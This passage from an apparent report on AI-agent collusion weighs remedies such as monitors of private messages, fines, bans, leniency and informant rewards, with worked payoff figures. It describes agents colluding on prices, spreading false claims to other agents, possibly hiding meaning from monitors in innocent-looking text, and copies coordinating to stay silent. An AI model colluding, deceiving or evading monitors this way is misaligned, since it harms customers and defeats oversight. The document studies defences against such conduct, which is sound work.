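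When sellers' products differ, hiding some sellers leaves buyers with less variety. In Lee's four-seller market, buyers get a surplus of 1.02 under ordinary competition and 0.36 under a monopoly. If the platform shows only the cheapest seller, competition for that place should drive the price down to cost. Buyers then get 1.00, so the lower price almost makes up for the lost variety. But if the sellers collude by taking turns to be shown, the most profitable price is about 1.80 and buyers get only 0.29, which is less than under a monopoly with all four sellers shown.

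Adding a competitor had the largest effect in Garra's experiment, but part of that effect was ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38 even when nobody is colluding. A regulator also can't add a seller as easily as a line in a prompt, because the seller has to make and deliver real goods.

The designer of a team of agents can make private coordination public. *Colosseum* tested a monitor that read a coalition's private messages and reported any coordination to the whole team. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 in 40 paired runs. In another test, colluding agents spread false claims about when a colleague was available. Other agents believed these claims in 8 of 40 cases, but in none when they could see a reliable record of the colleague's calendar. Researchers had told some agents to collude or mislead, and the monitor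 could read everything those agents wrote. Agents that hid their meaning in innocent-looking text would be harder to stop.

### Fines, exclusion and confession for software

Authorities designed the usual penalties for people and companies, which keep their identities and have something to lose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes equivalents for AI agents and lists many obstacles to using them. Most of these proposals are untested, but it is useful to ask what each remedy assumes about the offender.

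| Remedy | What it assumes | Does a copied or restarted agent fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | The offender wants to avoid the loss and is still there to pay | Only if its goal takes account of the loss; a restart may wipe out the debt |
| Exclusion | The offender cannot return under another name | No, unless a new identity is costly |
| Leniency | The offender knows something the authority doesn't, and fears that its partners will confess first | Often not; it may remember nothing, and its copies may all make the same choice |

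A fine can work on software even if it feels no fear. Garra's agents responded to damages because the damages reduced the profit they were trying to maximise. The same deduction would have no effect on an agent that pursued sales or market share instead.

Giving agents a lasting identity is a greater problem. A developer could respond to a ban by changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name. Suppose an operator gains 50 from collusion before anyone discovers it, the chance of discovery is 25 per cent, and a replacement agent costs nothing. Banning the agent would then not deter the operator. If the operator has to leave a deposit for each new agent and loses it on discovery, any deposit above 200 makes collusion unprofitable, because the expected loss is more than 50. A fine on the operator is also more reliable than a fine on the agent, because the operator is still there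 after the agent has gone.

Leniency works by making cartel members race to confess. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent chance of conviction, each member does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Two copies of one model with the same information may expect to make the same choice. If so, they would compare only both confessing with both staying silent, and silence is better. Random variation in their answers could still make them choose differently, so researchers would have to test whether copies stay silent.

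Agents may also have nothing useful to confess. A Q-learning program has no concept of collusion, and a language model retains only what its operator feeds back to it, so the operator's logs may already contain everything the agent could report. Confession is most useful when agents share information that the logs don't reveal, such as the key to a hidden code.

Banerjee (2023) proposed a kind of leniency that doesn't require a confession. A regulator promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. A brickworks guaranteed at least 300 a week during the price war would always gain by undercutting, because it would earn 360 in the first week and lose nothing afterwards. In theory, sellers return to competitive prices at once and the regulator never has to pay, though in practice they might stage price wars to collect the money.

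Some remedies also conflict with each other. A platform can hide agents' identities from one another so that they cannot form lasting partnerships, but it needs stable identities to fine or exclude them. To do both, it would have to know who each agent was without telling the others.

### Paying agents to betray each other

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents that report collusion among robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Designers of such machines may not want to wait for evidence of harm, because a collision cannot be undone. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. If another agent exposes it as a colluder, it loses money and the informant receives a reward. A program on a blockchain makes the payments automatically, and a cryptographic signature shows that a report came from a member of the group without revealing which one.

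Colluders could respond to rewards for informing by demanding collateral from one another, much as criminals exchange compromising information. If an agent expects to gain another 30 from collusion and would lose collateral of 50 by informing, the reward has to exceed 80 to make informing worthwhile. Agents might also collude first and report later, collecting both the profit and the reward.

False accusations are another danger, so an informant has to pay a deposit with each report and loses it if investigators reject the report. Suppose the reward is 90 and the deposit is 20. If investigators wrongly accept one false report in ten, a false accuser expects to lose 9. If they accept 60 per cent of true reports, an honest informant expects to gain 46. But if they accept true and false reports equally often, any deposit that discourages false reports also discourages true ones.

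Liu and colleagues report that in simulations and physical experiments, agents informed on one another and the systems performed about as well as without collusion. They say that their approach avoids costly detection, but someone still has to check whether a report is true. The scheme's theory assumes that agents are independent and seek their own payoff, and that the system's manager is honest. If the agents are copies that all pursue one goal, which copy receives a reward may make no difference to their behavior.

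### Cooperation worth keeping

Any remedy that makes agents distrust each other, or limits what they can say, may also suppress useful cooperation. For example, the monitor in *Colosseum* was instructed to flag any agents who privately agreed on which tasks to take, whether or not they discussed the effect on others. It would therefore also flag two agents who were only trying to avoid duplicating work. The published result measures how much the coalition's advantage fell, but not whether the team did its work better.

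Suppose a team handles 1,000 jobs. Private coordination saves 3 per job in 980 of them, and in the other 20, a coalition uses it to cause a loss of 50.

| | Loss prevented | Savings given up | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban all private messages | 1,000 | 2,940 | −1,940 |
| Monitor that stops 80% of coalitions and disrupts 10% of honest coordination | 800 | 294 | 506 |
| The same monitor, but it disrupts 30% of honest coordination | 800 | 882 | −82 |

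The monitor catches most coalitions in both versions, but it is worth having only if it rarely disturbs honest agents. Training agents to be less cooperative could also interfere with honest work. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated more in economic games than its incentives justified. That tendency may help sellers keep prices high, but it may also make the model better to work with.

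Agents acting for competing shops may need to exchange messages about deliveries or technical standards, but they seldom have a good reason to discuss future prices. A platform could block those discussions with little harm to customers, although agents could still collude by reading one another's public prices.
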